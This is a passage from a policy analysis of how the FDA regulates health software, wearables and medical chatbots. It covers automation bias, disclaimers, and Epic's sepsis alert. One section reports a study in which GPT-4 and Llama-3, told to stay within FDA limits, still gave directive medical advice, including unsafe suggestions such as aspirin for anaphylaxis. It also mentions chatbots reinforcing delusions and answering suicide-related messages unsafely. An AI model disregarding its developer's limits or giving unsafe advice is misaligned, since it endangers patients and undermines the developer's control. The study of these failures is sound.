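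### One answer or a list

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on suggestions from automated systems. The FDA distinguishes two kinds of error that can result. A doctor may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because the software gave no prompt.

In 2022 the FDA used automation bias to justify its rule on single outputs. It reasoned that users who see one answer, rather than a list, are more likely to accept it without considering other information. In 2026 it dropped this argument and discussed automation bias only under the fourth criterion, in connection with urgency and the level of automation.

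The agency cites little evidence. Cooley criticises it for relying on a single paper from 2004, before smartphones were widespread. The paper's age is a weak objection, since people may defer to newer machines just as readily. A bigger problem is that *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* is about urgent decisions, so it supports a rule about those better than a rule against single answers when the doctor has time to think.

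The 2022 rule also had a practical drawback. Covington explains that developers seemed to need a list of options for every situation, even when only one was clinically appropriate. If a guideline named one drug for a patient's infection, the developer would have to add drugs that the guideline does not recommend, and a doctor might choose one of them. The list would not necessarily make doctors defer less to the software either, because the FDA allowed developers to rank the options and a busy doctor may take the first.

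A genuine list still has one advantage because it reminds the doctor of alternatives when the software is wrong. The 2026 policy does little to replace that reminder. It applies when only one option is appropriate, but the doctor has no independent assurance that this is so. If the software misses signs of a resistant infection and recommends the wrong antibiotic, the recommendation looks the same to the doctor as a correct one. A maker could reduce the danger by showing which alternatives the software rejected and why. The FDA recommends that software point out missing or unexpected data, but it does not specifically ask for rejected alternatives.

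The case for dropping forced lists is therefore good, but dropping them leaves the doctor's review as the main protection against a wrong answer. How well that review works depends partly on the doctor. FDA Law Blog's *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation* (2017) observed that one benefit of decision support is that it makes the best doctors' expertise available to others, who are likely to rely on it more heavily. The doctors who gain most from the software may thus be the least able to notice its mistakes. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise device companies and think the FDA has at times been too conservative about low-risk software, also warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

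### Reviewing a language model's reasoning

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the January guidance as a way to promote AI innovation, but it mentions AI only in passing, as one of the methods a maker might summarise for users. Covington notes that the FDA does not explain how products based on generative AI, such as chatbots for clinicians, could meet the criteria. The fourth criterion is especially difficult for large language models to meet.

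Suppose a doctor asks such a model which antibiotic to prescribe. The model names one, cites a guideline and lists the facts in the patient's record that support the choice. Can the doctor independently review the basis for this recommendation?

If "basis" means the medical grounds, the doctor may be able to review it by opening the guideline and comparing it with the record, and can then disagree with the recommendation. A language model that cites real sources may be easier to check than older software that displays a score without reasons. But if "basis" means the process that produced the recommendation, the doctor cannot review it, because that process is a calculation over billions of numerical parameters. The model's written explanation is further output from the same calculation and may not reflect how the model arrived at the recommendation.

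The 2017 draft favoured the first meaning, since its test was whether the doctor could reach the same recommendation from public sources. The FDA's later examples are closer to the second. One example, mammogram software, fails partly because the doctor cannot learn which variables most influenced the suggestions or judge whether the results would apply to other patients. The developer of a general-purpose language model would struggle to provide either kind of information.

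However, the FDA has made disclosure somewhat easier. In 2022 it recommended that makers summarize the software's "logic or methods". It now recommends that they summarize the "general approach", in a level of detail that suits the user, and avoid information overload. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the change for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms. The change also makes it easier for a company to describe an opaque model in terms that appear to satisfy the fourth criterion.

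A narrow product is more likely to meet the criterion than a general chatbot. A company could build a tool that answers non-urgent questions about one disease, retrieves passages from named guidelines and displays them beside the patient's data. The company could then specify the inputs, test the tool on that task and publish the results. A general chatbot accepts almost any input and may answer an urgent question as readily as a routine one, unless its developer can reliably restrict it.

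Even with the narrow tool, some errors are much easier to catch than others. A doctor can check a quotation from a guideline in a minute or two, but may have to read the whole record to discover that the model overlooked a note about kidney disease. The tool was supposed to save the doctor that reading. The FDA says that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation. But the fourth statutory criterion depends on what the maker intends the software to enable, so a tool could meet it even if many doctors accept its answers without checking them.

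## Health apps and chatbots used by patients

Congress limited its exclusion for clinical decision support to software that advises health professionals. A program that warns about drug interactions may therefore fall outside the FDA's authority when offered to pharmacists but be a medical device when offered to patients. The reasoning is that a trained professional can check the software's advice and overrule it, whereas most patients cannot tell whether it is right. The distinction is crude, since someone who has managed diabetes for thirty years may know more about insulin doses than a newly qualified doctor.

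Software for patients counts as a device only if it meets the basic definition of one and does not qualify for the exclusion for wellness software. If it is a device, other FDA policies determine whether the agency acts. In 2017, the FDA proposed leniency for some patient software, but it did not include this in its final guidance on decision support.

### Three groups of apps

The most important of these policies is the 2013 one on mobile medical apps, which the FDA renamed in 2019 to cover software functions on any platform. The policy sorts functions into three groups. Some are not devices, such as a medical dictionary or an app that books appointments. Others are or may be devices, but the FDA does not enforce its device requirements for them because it considers the risk low. The FDA oversees the rest, which are device functions that could endanger a patient if they did not work as intended.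 Examples include an app that controls an insulin pump and one that turns a phone into an electronic stethoscope.

Mental health apps fall into all three groups. An app that plays relaxing music is not a device. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) gives two examples of devices under enforcement discretion. One offers a "skill of the day" to people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition, to use when they feel more anxious. The other sends reminders and encouragement to people recovering from addiction. The FDA oversees computerized behavioural therapy, which supplements a patient's usual care for a specific disorder under a prescriber's supervision.

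The FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices by November 2025, while app stores offered tens of thousands of mental health apps, mostly as wellness products. The agency acknowledged that users may not know the difference between the two.

Under the policy, the FDA also exercises enforcement discretion for symptom checkers that take a checklist of common symptoms, list possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. But it oversees software that analyzes a patient's data to diagnose that patient or recommend treatment. The two were fairly easy to tell apart when a symptom checker was a fixed questionnaire, but a chatbot can do both in one conversation. It can begin by listing possible causes of a headache and, three questions later, tell the user which one they have and what to take for it.

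### The pandemic policy for psychiatric software

In April 2020 the FDA suspended several requirements for software that treats psychiatric disorders, so that people could get help without visiting a clinic. Its *Enforcement Policy for Digital Health Devices For Treating Psychiatric Disorders* covered conditions such as depression, insomnia and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A maker could sell its product without getting 510(k) clearance, registering with the FDA, or reporting corrections and recalls. The main condition was that the product not create an "undue risk" in light of the emergency. The FDA also made recommendations on testing, cybersecurity and labelling.

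The FDA did not suspend adverse event reporting. In that respect the policy was stricter than the one for wellness products, as it should have been for software that claimed to treat illness. The agency also tied the policy to the public health emergency, so companies knew from the start that it would end, but not when.

Akili, a maker of therapeutic video games, used the policy in April 2020 to release a game for children with ADHD, and obtained De Novo authorisation that June. Big Health sold programs for insomnia and anxiety under the same policy. The emergency ended on 11 May 2023, and the FDA allowed a further 180 days, until 7 November. A company could keep selling after that date if the FDA had already accepted its application for review. In June 2023, Akili released a non-prescription version of its game for adults, which the FDA cleared a year later. The FDA cleared both of Big Health's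 programs in 2024.

These companies had clinical trials to submit. A company without such evidence could withdraw its product, or stop claiming that it treated a disorder and sell much the same software as a wellness app. Because the policy had suspended registration, the FDA had no complete list of the products sold under the policy and could not easily count how many companies chose each option.

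### General chatbots

A general chatbot such as ChatGPT might correct a student's essay, explain a cholesterol result and comfort someone with panic attacks. If three companies sold these services separately, the FDA could examine each company's claims. Clearly, a product sold to treat panic disorder would be a medical device and an essay tool would not. But a single model provides all three services, and its developer may make no medical claims for the FDA to examine.

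A general chatbot resembles the lamp app sold for general lighting if it is judged only by its developer's statements, but its design is more ambiguous. In 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published HealthBench, a test of how well AI models handle conversations about health. A developer that trains a model to do well on such a test has designed it, at least in part, to answer medical questions.

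The FDA relied on similar evidence against WHOOP, but WHOOP's blood pressure feature had a single purpose, and the company could have switched it off. The developer of a general chatbot could train it to refuse medical questions, but the chatbot would then refuse many questions whose answers are in ordinary library books.

The argument for treating a chatbot as a device is stronger when its developer presents it for a narrower purpose. A developer that advertises a chatbot character as a therapist for depression is claiming that it treats a disease, even if the character runs on a general model. The consumer health services launched in 2026 are harder to classify. In January, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate section of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and data from wellness apps, and Anthropic began letting some Claude users connect health records. OpenAI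 states that its service is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Explaining a term in a blood test or suggesting questions for a doctor resembles patient education, but telling users what the results probably mean for them comes close to the patient-specific analysis that the FDA says it oversees.

FDA officials have said little about the regulatory status of these products. In a January 2026 interview with Fox Business, Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said companies could offer software without FDA regulation if it simply provides information. He did not specify there when an answer about one person's symptoms stops being information. By August, Kyle Diamantas was acting commissioner (FDA, 2026).

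The agency came closest to a written position that month, in a discussion paper on generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) quotes the FDA's acknowledgement that companies increasingly offer generative AI functions in healthcare, "some or all of which" may not be the focus of FDA oversight. This wording doesn't settle whether those functions are devices, because the FDA uses it both for software that is not a device and for devices on which it chooses not to enforce requirements. The FDA could later enforce device requirements against general chatbots only if they are devices.

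### The advisory committee of November 2025

The FDA had a chance to discuss general chatbots on 6 November 2025, when its Digital Health Advisory Committee, which gives the agency outside advice, met to consider generative AI for mental health. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, began by saying that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools. It would consider only products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent mental health conditions. The FDA had not yet authorised any such device that used generative AI.

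The FDA asked the committee about a hypothetical product, a language model that a doctor prescribes to an adult with major depression who has refused therapy. It then loosened the restrictions in the scenario step by step. First, the company would sell the product without a prescription to people with a diagnosis. Next, the product would diagnose depression itself, with no professional involved, and then diagnose and treat several conditions related to sadness. Finally, the company would offer it to children and adolescents.

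The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that the committee saw benefits in earlier and wider access to therapy, especially in rural areas. But members were more comfortable with the product treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. They wanted a professional to evaluate the patient before prescribing the product, and discussed whether trials should show that an autonomous version performs as well as one with human involvement. They also wanted companies to monitor products after sale and keep each product's function from drifting from its intended use. For children, they called for large trials and a clear distinction between wellness and medical care.

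The best evidence of benefit came from Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team trained a chatbot called Therabot on therapy dialogues written by experts. In a randomized trial, its users' symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved considerably. However, the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, which the committee thought may not be an ideal control for studies of this kind. People on a waiting list know they are receiving nothing, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the therapy from that of having something to talk to.

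Members of the public disagreed about which products count as wellness products. Thomas Hull described Ash, a consumer app from Slingshot AI that helps users with stress and relationships, and argued that such products can remain low risk under existing guidance. Diana Zuckerman, who leads the National Center for Health Research, replied in effect that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user may move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient wanted the FDA to regulate AI companions as devices. Two academics, William Agnew and Desmond Ong, discussed the general chatbots that Bhatt had set aside. They presented evidence that language models can reinforce delusions and respond unsafely to users who mention suicide, and said that some had already contributed to harm.

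Zuckerman's objection is difficult to answer within the FDA's scheme because the agency classifies an app by its maker's intentions before anyone uses it, while the purpose of a conversation can change halfway through. Hull replied that Ash repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose them and that they should also seek professional care. This may help users who are well enough to follow the advice, but Zuckerman doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed such warnings.

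The FDA's approach also rewards companies for claiming less. A company that says its chatbot treats depression faces clinical trials and premarket review, while a company whose general chatbot gives similar help without claiming to treat anything may face neither. Basing regulation on claims makes some sense, because a medical claim encourages people to rely on a product. But Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the committee that many adults and teenagers already turn to language models for psychological support, whatever the developers claim.

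### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither guidance nor draft guidance, and according to the FDA's web page for it, it does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the paper covers products that already meet the legal definition of a device and in which generative AI is integral to the output or function. The FDA paper therefore leaves out the question that matters most for general chatbots, which is whether they meet that definition.

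The FDA proposes to judge risk on two axes. One is how independently the software acts, and Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels:

- It gives information without directing the user to do anything.
- It directs the user to take an action.
- It takes an action under a health professional's supervision.
- It acts fully autonomously.

The other axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) contrasts software that gives a risk score for a future cardiovascular event with software that tells a patient to seek emergency care. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA describes directiveness as a possible continuum, so the levels may not be sharply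 separate.

A chatbot that tells a man with chest pain to call an ambulance is directing an action, so it ranks higher on the first axis, independence, than one that only informs him that chest pain often comes from a strained muscle. But that information may lead a man having a heart attack to stay at home, and the second axis has to account for this danger. Lenz compares the two axes to an established method for assessing device risk, which considers the probability and severity of harm. Independence is only a rough guide to probability, because a chatbot that only informs may be wrong more often than one that acts.

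The FDA is considering a process for reviewing software before sale that is modelled on how doctors train and qualify. A company would first test its software on standard sets of questions or cases, then confirm the results in a clinical setting. For example, the company might run the software alongside normal care or have it talk to actors trained to play patients.

A language model's performance can change after sale without any decision by the company that sells the health product, because another company may update the underlying model. The FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, and suggests they could repeat the standard tests periodically, have clinicians review samples of the output, and watch for declining performance. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device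 companies, says that the FDA has offered this exchange before but has been reluctant to make it in practice, and that the monitoring proposals may require new legal authority.

The developer of an underlying model could also voluntarily file information about it with the FDA, and device makers could cite that information in their own applications. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that such a filing would not authorise the model for any medical use. A developer could therefore help dozens of companies through review without the FDA deciding whether the developer's own chatbot is a device.

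### The responses

The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments, which gave widely differing advice. The American Medical Association (AMA) called for oversight based on risk. Few would object to that in principle, but there is disagreement about how to measure risk and what oversight should follow from the measurement.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the framework's two axes but finds the line between informing and directing unclear. It agrees with the FDA that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an answer less directive, but it wants positive criteria and worked examples. It also asks the FDA to count both the harm from sending people to hospital needlessly and the harm from failing to send them when they need to go. The Chamber warns that if requirements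 increase sharply at each line on the grid, companies will design products around the lines instead of the risks, a warning that the history of wellness claims supports.

The Chamber also opposes any presumption that software for patients is riskier than software for professionals. It compares a tool that gathers information for a patient's next appointment with one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. The distinction is fair, but both tools are for patients, so it does not show that patients are as able as doctors to catch the same mistake.

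At the 2025 meeting, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen argued that the FDA must consider changes in a model's behaviour before authorising it, rather than leave them to later monitoring. He also worried that companies could cite the authorisation to defend themselves when injured users sought compensation. The Chamber opposes testing a model's general "competency" and wants tests of specific tasks. That would suit a narrow product, but nobody can list in advance every task that users will give a general chatbot. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the United States, the states license doctors, so software that practises something like medicine could end up covered by neither FDA regulation nor state licensing.

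The Chamber asked the FDA to decide first whether each function is a device. By early November the agency had not done so for general chatbots. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the agency planned to develop a policy, and a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance only years later. In the meantime it made policy through individual decisions, such as authorising devices with plans for future software changes from 2020, before Congress had explicitly provided for such plans. Companies may likewise learn more from the first generative AI device to pass review than from the next paper, but a decision about a product that claims to be a device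 will not settle whether a chatbot that makes no such claim is one.

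## How the policies shaped product design

A company whose product falls under one of the FDA's lenient policies avoids months of review and often the cost of a clinical study, so it has a reason to adjust the features that the FDA uses to decide which products qualify. For wearables, the FDA looks mainly at the maker's claims. For software that advises doctors, it looks at the type of data, the form of the answer, the urgency of the decision and the explanation. The FDA treats these features as rough indicators of the risk that someone will rely on a wrong output, but a company can change them without reducing that risk.

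One can test whether a product's function has changed, or only its wording, by giving the old and new versions the same data from the same person. If the outputs match, the company has changed only how it describes or displays them. That can still affect how much people trust a reading, but it does not make the reading more accurate.

### Rewritten claims and narrower inputs

WHOOP responded to its warning letter mostly by changing wording and display. According to the company, a wearer would have received the same blood pressure estimates before and after the changes.

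Advice to other companies has a similar emphasis. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Eases Wellness Device Regulation, But Marketing Is Still Key* (2026), by a lawyer at a medical device company, urges makers of wearables to re-evaluate their claims.

WHOOP has been moving closer to medicine. *Why would you pay $359 for the most expensive Whoop membership?* (Washenko, 2026) notes that the tier with blood pressure estimates also detects atrial fibrillation, and that customers can pay for the tier from tax-advantaged health accounts. *WHOOP says its most engaged members are 65 or older* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports that chief executive Will Ahmed described a shift from athletic recovery to chronic care. That shift may rest on features the FDA has cleared, so it does not prove that WHOOP intends the blood pressure estimates for patients. But hypertension is more common among older people,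 so falsely normal readings are likely to endanger more older members than young athletes.

Developers of clinical software received advice about wording too. After the FDA's 2022 guidance, the law firm Cooley told them that a product's legal status could depend on describing its output "as a consideration, rather than a risk score or probability". If developers change the wording but not the calculation, the doctor gets a less precise version of the same result.

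Cooley also advised developers to "show their work" by describing the software's inputs, data and validation in plain language. Doctors could then check this information, although Cooley doubted that those without a background in data science would learn much from it. Checking is harder with language models. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a paper on liability for misdiagnosis, warns that a model may cite a real source that does not support its claim. A doctor would discover this only by opening the source.

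The 2022 guidance also gave developers a reason to list several options even when one would be enough. It is unclear how many did so, because the public evidence is mostly lawyers' descriptions of the rule, and developers who conclude that their software needs no review have no reason to send it to the FDA.

In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey reports that Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute sees two radiology uses in the January 2026 guidance as a reversal of the FDA's earlier position. The guidance requires developers to build software that works only from a radiologist's written findings, not from images. This design ensures that a professional has looked at the scan first, which protects patients from a model that reads images badly, but it also means the software cannot spot a tumour that the radiologist missed.

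The rule on sensor signals involves a similar trade-off. Cooley observed that the FDA's definitions exclude virtually all software that analyzes continuous monitoring data. A developer could avoid review by using one reading instead of a week of readings, even if the full week would predict better.

### Apple's notifications and WHOOP's estimates

Apple sought clearance for a feature that addresses the same condition as WHOOP's. Its watch analyzes pulse signals over 30 days and notifies the wearer if the signals show signs of hypertension. According to RegDataLab's *510(k) K250507*, the FDA received Apple's application on 21 February 2025 and cleared the feature on 11 September.

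Apple withheld the feature in the meantime. Medical Economics (2025) reported the day before the clearance that Apple would not enable it for US users until the FDA had decided. After the clearance, Apple planned to release it the following week in 150 countries and regions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Watch Hypertension Detector Coming Next Week After FDA Nod* (2025). WHOOP had already been selling its own feature for months without clearance.

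| | Apple's hypertension notifications | WHOOP's Blood Pressure Insights |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory route | FDA clearance in September 2025 | On sale as a wellness feature in 2025; enforcement discretion confirmed in June 2026 |
| Claim | Notifies undiagnosed adults of possible hypertension | Helps users see how blood pressure relates to sleep, stress and exercise |
| What the wearer sees | A notification, with no blood pressure reading | Daily systolic and diastolic estimates, with no diagnosis |
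| Calibration | None | Once, with a blood pressure cuff |
| Public evidence | A study of 2,229 people, with error rates | A company statement that it trained the model on data from over 11,000 members and validated it against clinical readings |

In Apple's (2025) study, participants wore the watch for 30 days and measured their blood pressure at home with a cuff, and 1,863 of them provided enough data. The watch notified 41.2 percent of those with hypertension, and 53.7 percent of those with the more severe stage 2. It sent no notification to 92.3 percent of those without hypertension. Of the 340 people it notified, 241 had hypertension.

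A product can pass review and still miss most cases. The Japanese device regulator, PMDA, records that the goal set in advance for Apple's hypertension feature was to detect only 30 percent of cases. But doctors can look up how often the feature is wrong, and Apple warns users during setup that not everyone with hypertension will get a notification. Apple also excludes pregnant women, people under 22 and those who already have a diagnosis.

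Clearance also lets Apple name the disease. A wellness band that detected the same pattern could say only that seeing a health professional might help. The FDA restricts such messages so that people do not treat a wellness product as a diagnostic one, but the vaguer wording may also give wearers less reason to check with a cuff when the warning is correct.

The comparison cannot show that review caused these differences. Apple already had at least ten other FDA clearances and could afford a large study, so it might have tested the feature just as carefully without being required to. It may have left out a blood pressure reading because its sensor could not support one. If the feature was ready when Apple applied, review also made people with undiagnosed hypertension wait more than six months for a warning that some of them needed.

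### Telling a language model to stay within the limits

The developer of a general chatbot can try to keep it within the FDA's limits by instructing the model. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether this works. They told GPT-4 and Llama-3, in versions from May and October 2024, that each was a decision support tool without FDA authorisation and could support a doctor's judgement but not replace or direct it. The instruction, based on the FDA's 2022 guidance, also warned against giving a specific diagnosis or treatment, especially in an emergency.

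The researchers then made three requests in each of five specialties and repeated each set five times:

- **Preventive care:** Both models' final answers stayed within the limits. Llama-3 sometimes began to give device-like advice and then replaced it with a refusal.
- **An emergency, such as cardiac arrest or sepsis:** GPT-4 gave device-like advice in every response, and Llama-3 in 52 percent.
- **A plea from an intern who did not know what to do:** GPT-4 gave device-like advice in 80 percent of responses, and Llama-3 in 36 percent.

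Weissman and colleagues repeated the experiment after adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance to the instruction. The overall rates in emergencies did not change. GPT-4's rate after the intern's plea fell to 68 percent, while Llama-3's rose to 76 percent.

An instruction alone therefore did not reliably keep these models within the limits. The answers that broke the rule were not necessarily unsafe. Some advised first aid, such as calling an ambulance or giving naloxone for an opioid overdose, which a compliant model would have withheld. Weissman and colleagues considered every suggestion clinically appropriate, but this is hard to accept because their own examples include Llama-3 recommending aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose.

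The FDA's 2026 leniency towards single recommendations would not cover the emergency answers, since it excludes urgent decisions.

The closest newer work is *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), which audited 41 models. It asked each model for advice on 19 mental health cases, described in the words of a clinician, a relative and the patient. It is not a replication, because it did not tell the models to stay within FDA limits.

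One case concerned binge-eating disorder, for which the FDA has approved only one drug, lisdexamfetamine. When a patient asked about medication, the models recommended this drug in 79 percent of replies. When asked only what they would recommend, the models named it in 92 percent of replies to clinicians but 18 percent of replies to patients. They gave a dose in 70 of 240 mentions of the drug to clinicians and in 4 of 265 to patients and relatives.

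This difference in substance resembles the legal distinction between software for professionals and software for patients, but it does not show that developers were responding to the law. The models may have been matching the vocabulary of the question, since the clinician's version named the diagnosis and used medical abbreviations, while the patient's version was informal and full of misspellings.

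A developer can get more dependable control by limiting what the model can do. UpDoc did this with its insulin management software. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*, the FDA cleared the prescription-only product on 29 September 2025. A language model talks to the patient and records blood glucose, meals and symptoms, while a separate service carries out dosing instructions that a physician has set. The model could still record a wrong glucose value, but it does not choose the dosing rules. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that UpDoc describes the product as the first medical device software to use patient-facing language models.

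*Reaching the last mile?* (2026) describes a similar incentive in the European Union. Whether a chatbot is a medical device there depends on its purpose, not its technical design. If it is a device, its maker must show that it is safe, and fixed rules are easier to validate than free-form text. UpDoc may have had other reasons to keep dosing separate, but its example suggests that having to pass review can improve a design in ways that avoiding review does not.

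### Disclaimers in chatbot replies

Disclaimers are among the easiest changes a chatbot developer can make, yet they have become rarer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted replies that explicitly said the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of replies with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent in 2022 to 0.97 percent in 2025, although the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

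Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for questions about medical images, from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure does not fit their other results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash attached disclaimers to between 26 and 69 percent of its replies, depending on the type of image, and a simple average across the four 2025 models is about 10 percent.

Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, counted advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, and their results look very different from those of a study that did not. They sent 227 real patient questions to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 replies, 97 percent indicated that the user should consult a professional, and the advice was stronger when the case was more urgent.

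Flathers and colleagues found that 85 percent of replies recommended a professional but only 11 percent included a disclaimer. Disclaimer rates varied widely between models, with 21 of the 41 including one in fewer than 2 percent of replies and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 91 percent. Many models therefore rarely mention their limits but still send people to doctors. Telling someone with chest pain to go to hospital is more useful than telling them that the model can't replace a doctor.

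Results for images vary more. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of advice on low back pain, found disclaimers in 82.8 percent of text answers but only 28 percent of image answers. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 60 to 97 percent of answers about children's hip X-rays, depending on the model, even though it tested older models. The studies used different prompts and definitions, so they do not establish a common trend.

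Users may learn little even from frequent disclaimers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1 gave disclaimers for a case and how often it gave potentially harmful answers for that case.

The FDA's January 2026 leniency cannot explain the decline in disclaimers that Sharma and colleagues found, because the decline happened earlier, mostly while the stricter 2022 guidance was in force. They say they cannot identify the cause without knowing how companies build their models. Models that interpreted images more accurately gave disclaimers less often, but this is only a correlation.

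Developers may also see little legal value in repeating a disclaimer in every reply if they have already stated it elsewhere, as OpenAI has for ChatGPT Health. Martin and Peile (2026), two students writing for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argue that the service's intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms despite the disclaimer. The FDA took a similar view of WHOOP's disclaimers in 2025 but has not said whether that reasoning applies to general chatbots.

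### Safer design or careful wording

For wellness products, the evidence suggests that the FDA's policy mainly led companies to word their claims carefully. WHOOP kept its estimates but changed how it described and displayed them, and the policy required little more. The case that the policy made design safer is stronger for clinical software, where a developer may have to leave out scans or give doctors an explanation they can check. But these requirements don't prove that developers made the changes or that patients benefited. There is also no public count of the useful features that companies abandoned because they could not fit them within the policy or afford review.

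Researchers could test this by comparing the same products before and after January 2026, when the FDA changed its position on single recommendations. They could measure how often doctors accept a wrong recommendation with each version. If developers drop the extra options from their lists and doctors make no more mistakes than before, the lists were probably there to satisfy the FDA. If mistakes increase, the old rule was protecting patients.

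## What harms occurred and why they are hard to count

The general wellness policy may have allowed a wristband to give people falsely normal readings. It also suspends registration and adverse event reporting, which removes the main record of such harm. The FDA may never learn of the false readings unless a doctor or patient chooses to report them, and it has no count of how many people wear the band.

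Other records fill only part of the gap. Accuracy studies show how often a product is wrong, but they cover only the products researchers choose to test, and a wrong reading does not always injure anyone. Hospitals record a stroke, but usually not that the patient had been getting reassuring readings from a wristband for two years. A poison centre may get a call about someone who took too much insulin after a false glucose reading, but probably not about someone who skipped a dose they needed. Lawsuits can uncover chat logs and company documents that researchers never see, but people sue mainly over severe injuries they can link to a product, and many cases settle before a court decides what happened.

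### Which harms are evidence about the policy

A product may be on sale without review because Congress has excluded it from review, because the FDA has announced that it will not enforce its requirements for that type of product, or because the company skipped a review that the FDA thinks is required and the agency has not acted. Only harm from products covered by an FDA announcement is direct evidence about announced non-enforcement.

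| Product | Legal status | Direct evidence about announced non-enforcement? |
|---|---|---|
| Food diaries, workout logs, and decision support that meets all four criteria | Excluded by statute | No |
| Blood pressure and blood oxygen estimates sold for wellness | Covered by announced non-enforcement if they meet the FDA's conditions | Yes |
| Epic's hospital sepsis alert | A device on the FDA's reading, but in use without review | No |
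| Watches and rings sold to measure glucose in people with diabetes | Unauthorised devices | No |
| General chatbots that answer medical questions | Unsettled | Not unless the FDA treats them as devices that it has chosen to leave alone |

Researchers know most about the sepsis alert and chatbots, and least about the wellness sensors that the FDA's policy actually covers.

### Epic's sepsis alert

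Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to die the longer treatment is delayed. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic included it in the records software that hospitals already used, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it without FDA review.

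An account published by the law firm Epstein Becker Green describes such predictive tools as a "gray area" until the FDA's 2022 guidance classed them as devices. *Strengthening the use of artificial intelligence within healthcare delivery organizations* (2024) reported that hospitals still used sepsis software broadly and routinely, although no commercial product had FDA clearance. It found no public record of a hospital switching the software off over legal concerns, or of the FDA acting against a hospital for using it. The FDA had never announced that it would tolerate the software, and its 2019 proposal for leniency would not have covered it because sepsis is a critical condition.

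The best-known test of the alert came about three years after its release. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert and compared the alerts with what happened to the patients:

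- The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18 percent.
- It missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 percent.
- It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7 percent of the cases.

The last figure is the best measure of the alert's value, because an alert helps only if doctors have not already acted. About 12 percent of the alerts were correct. Co-author Karandeep Singh explained in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that a hospital would therefore have to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis.

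The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83 for its model, but the Michigan team found 0.63. Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false positives, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But a higher threshold would also have missed more cases and left the AUC unchanged.

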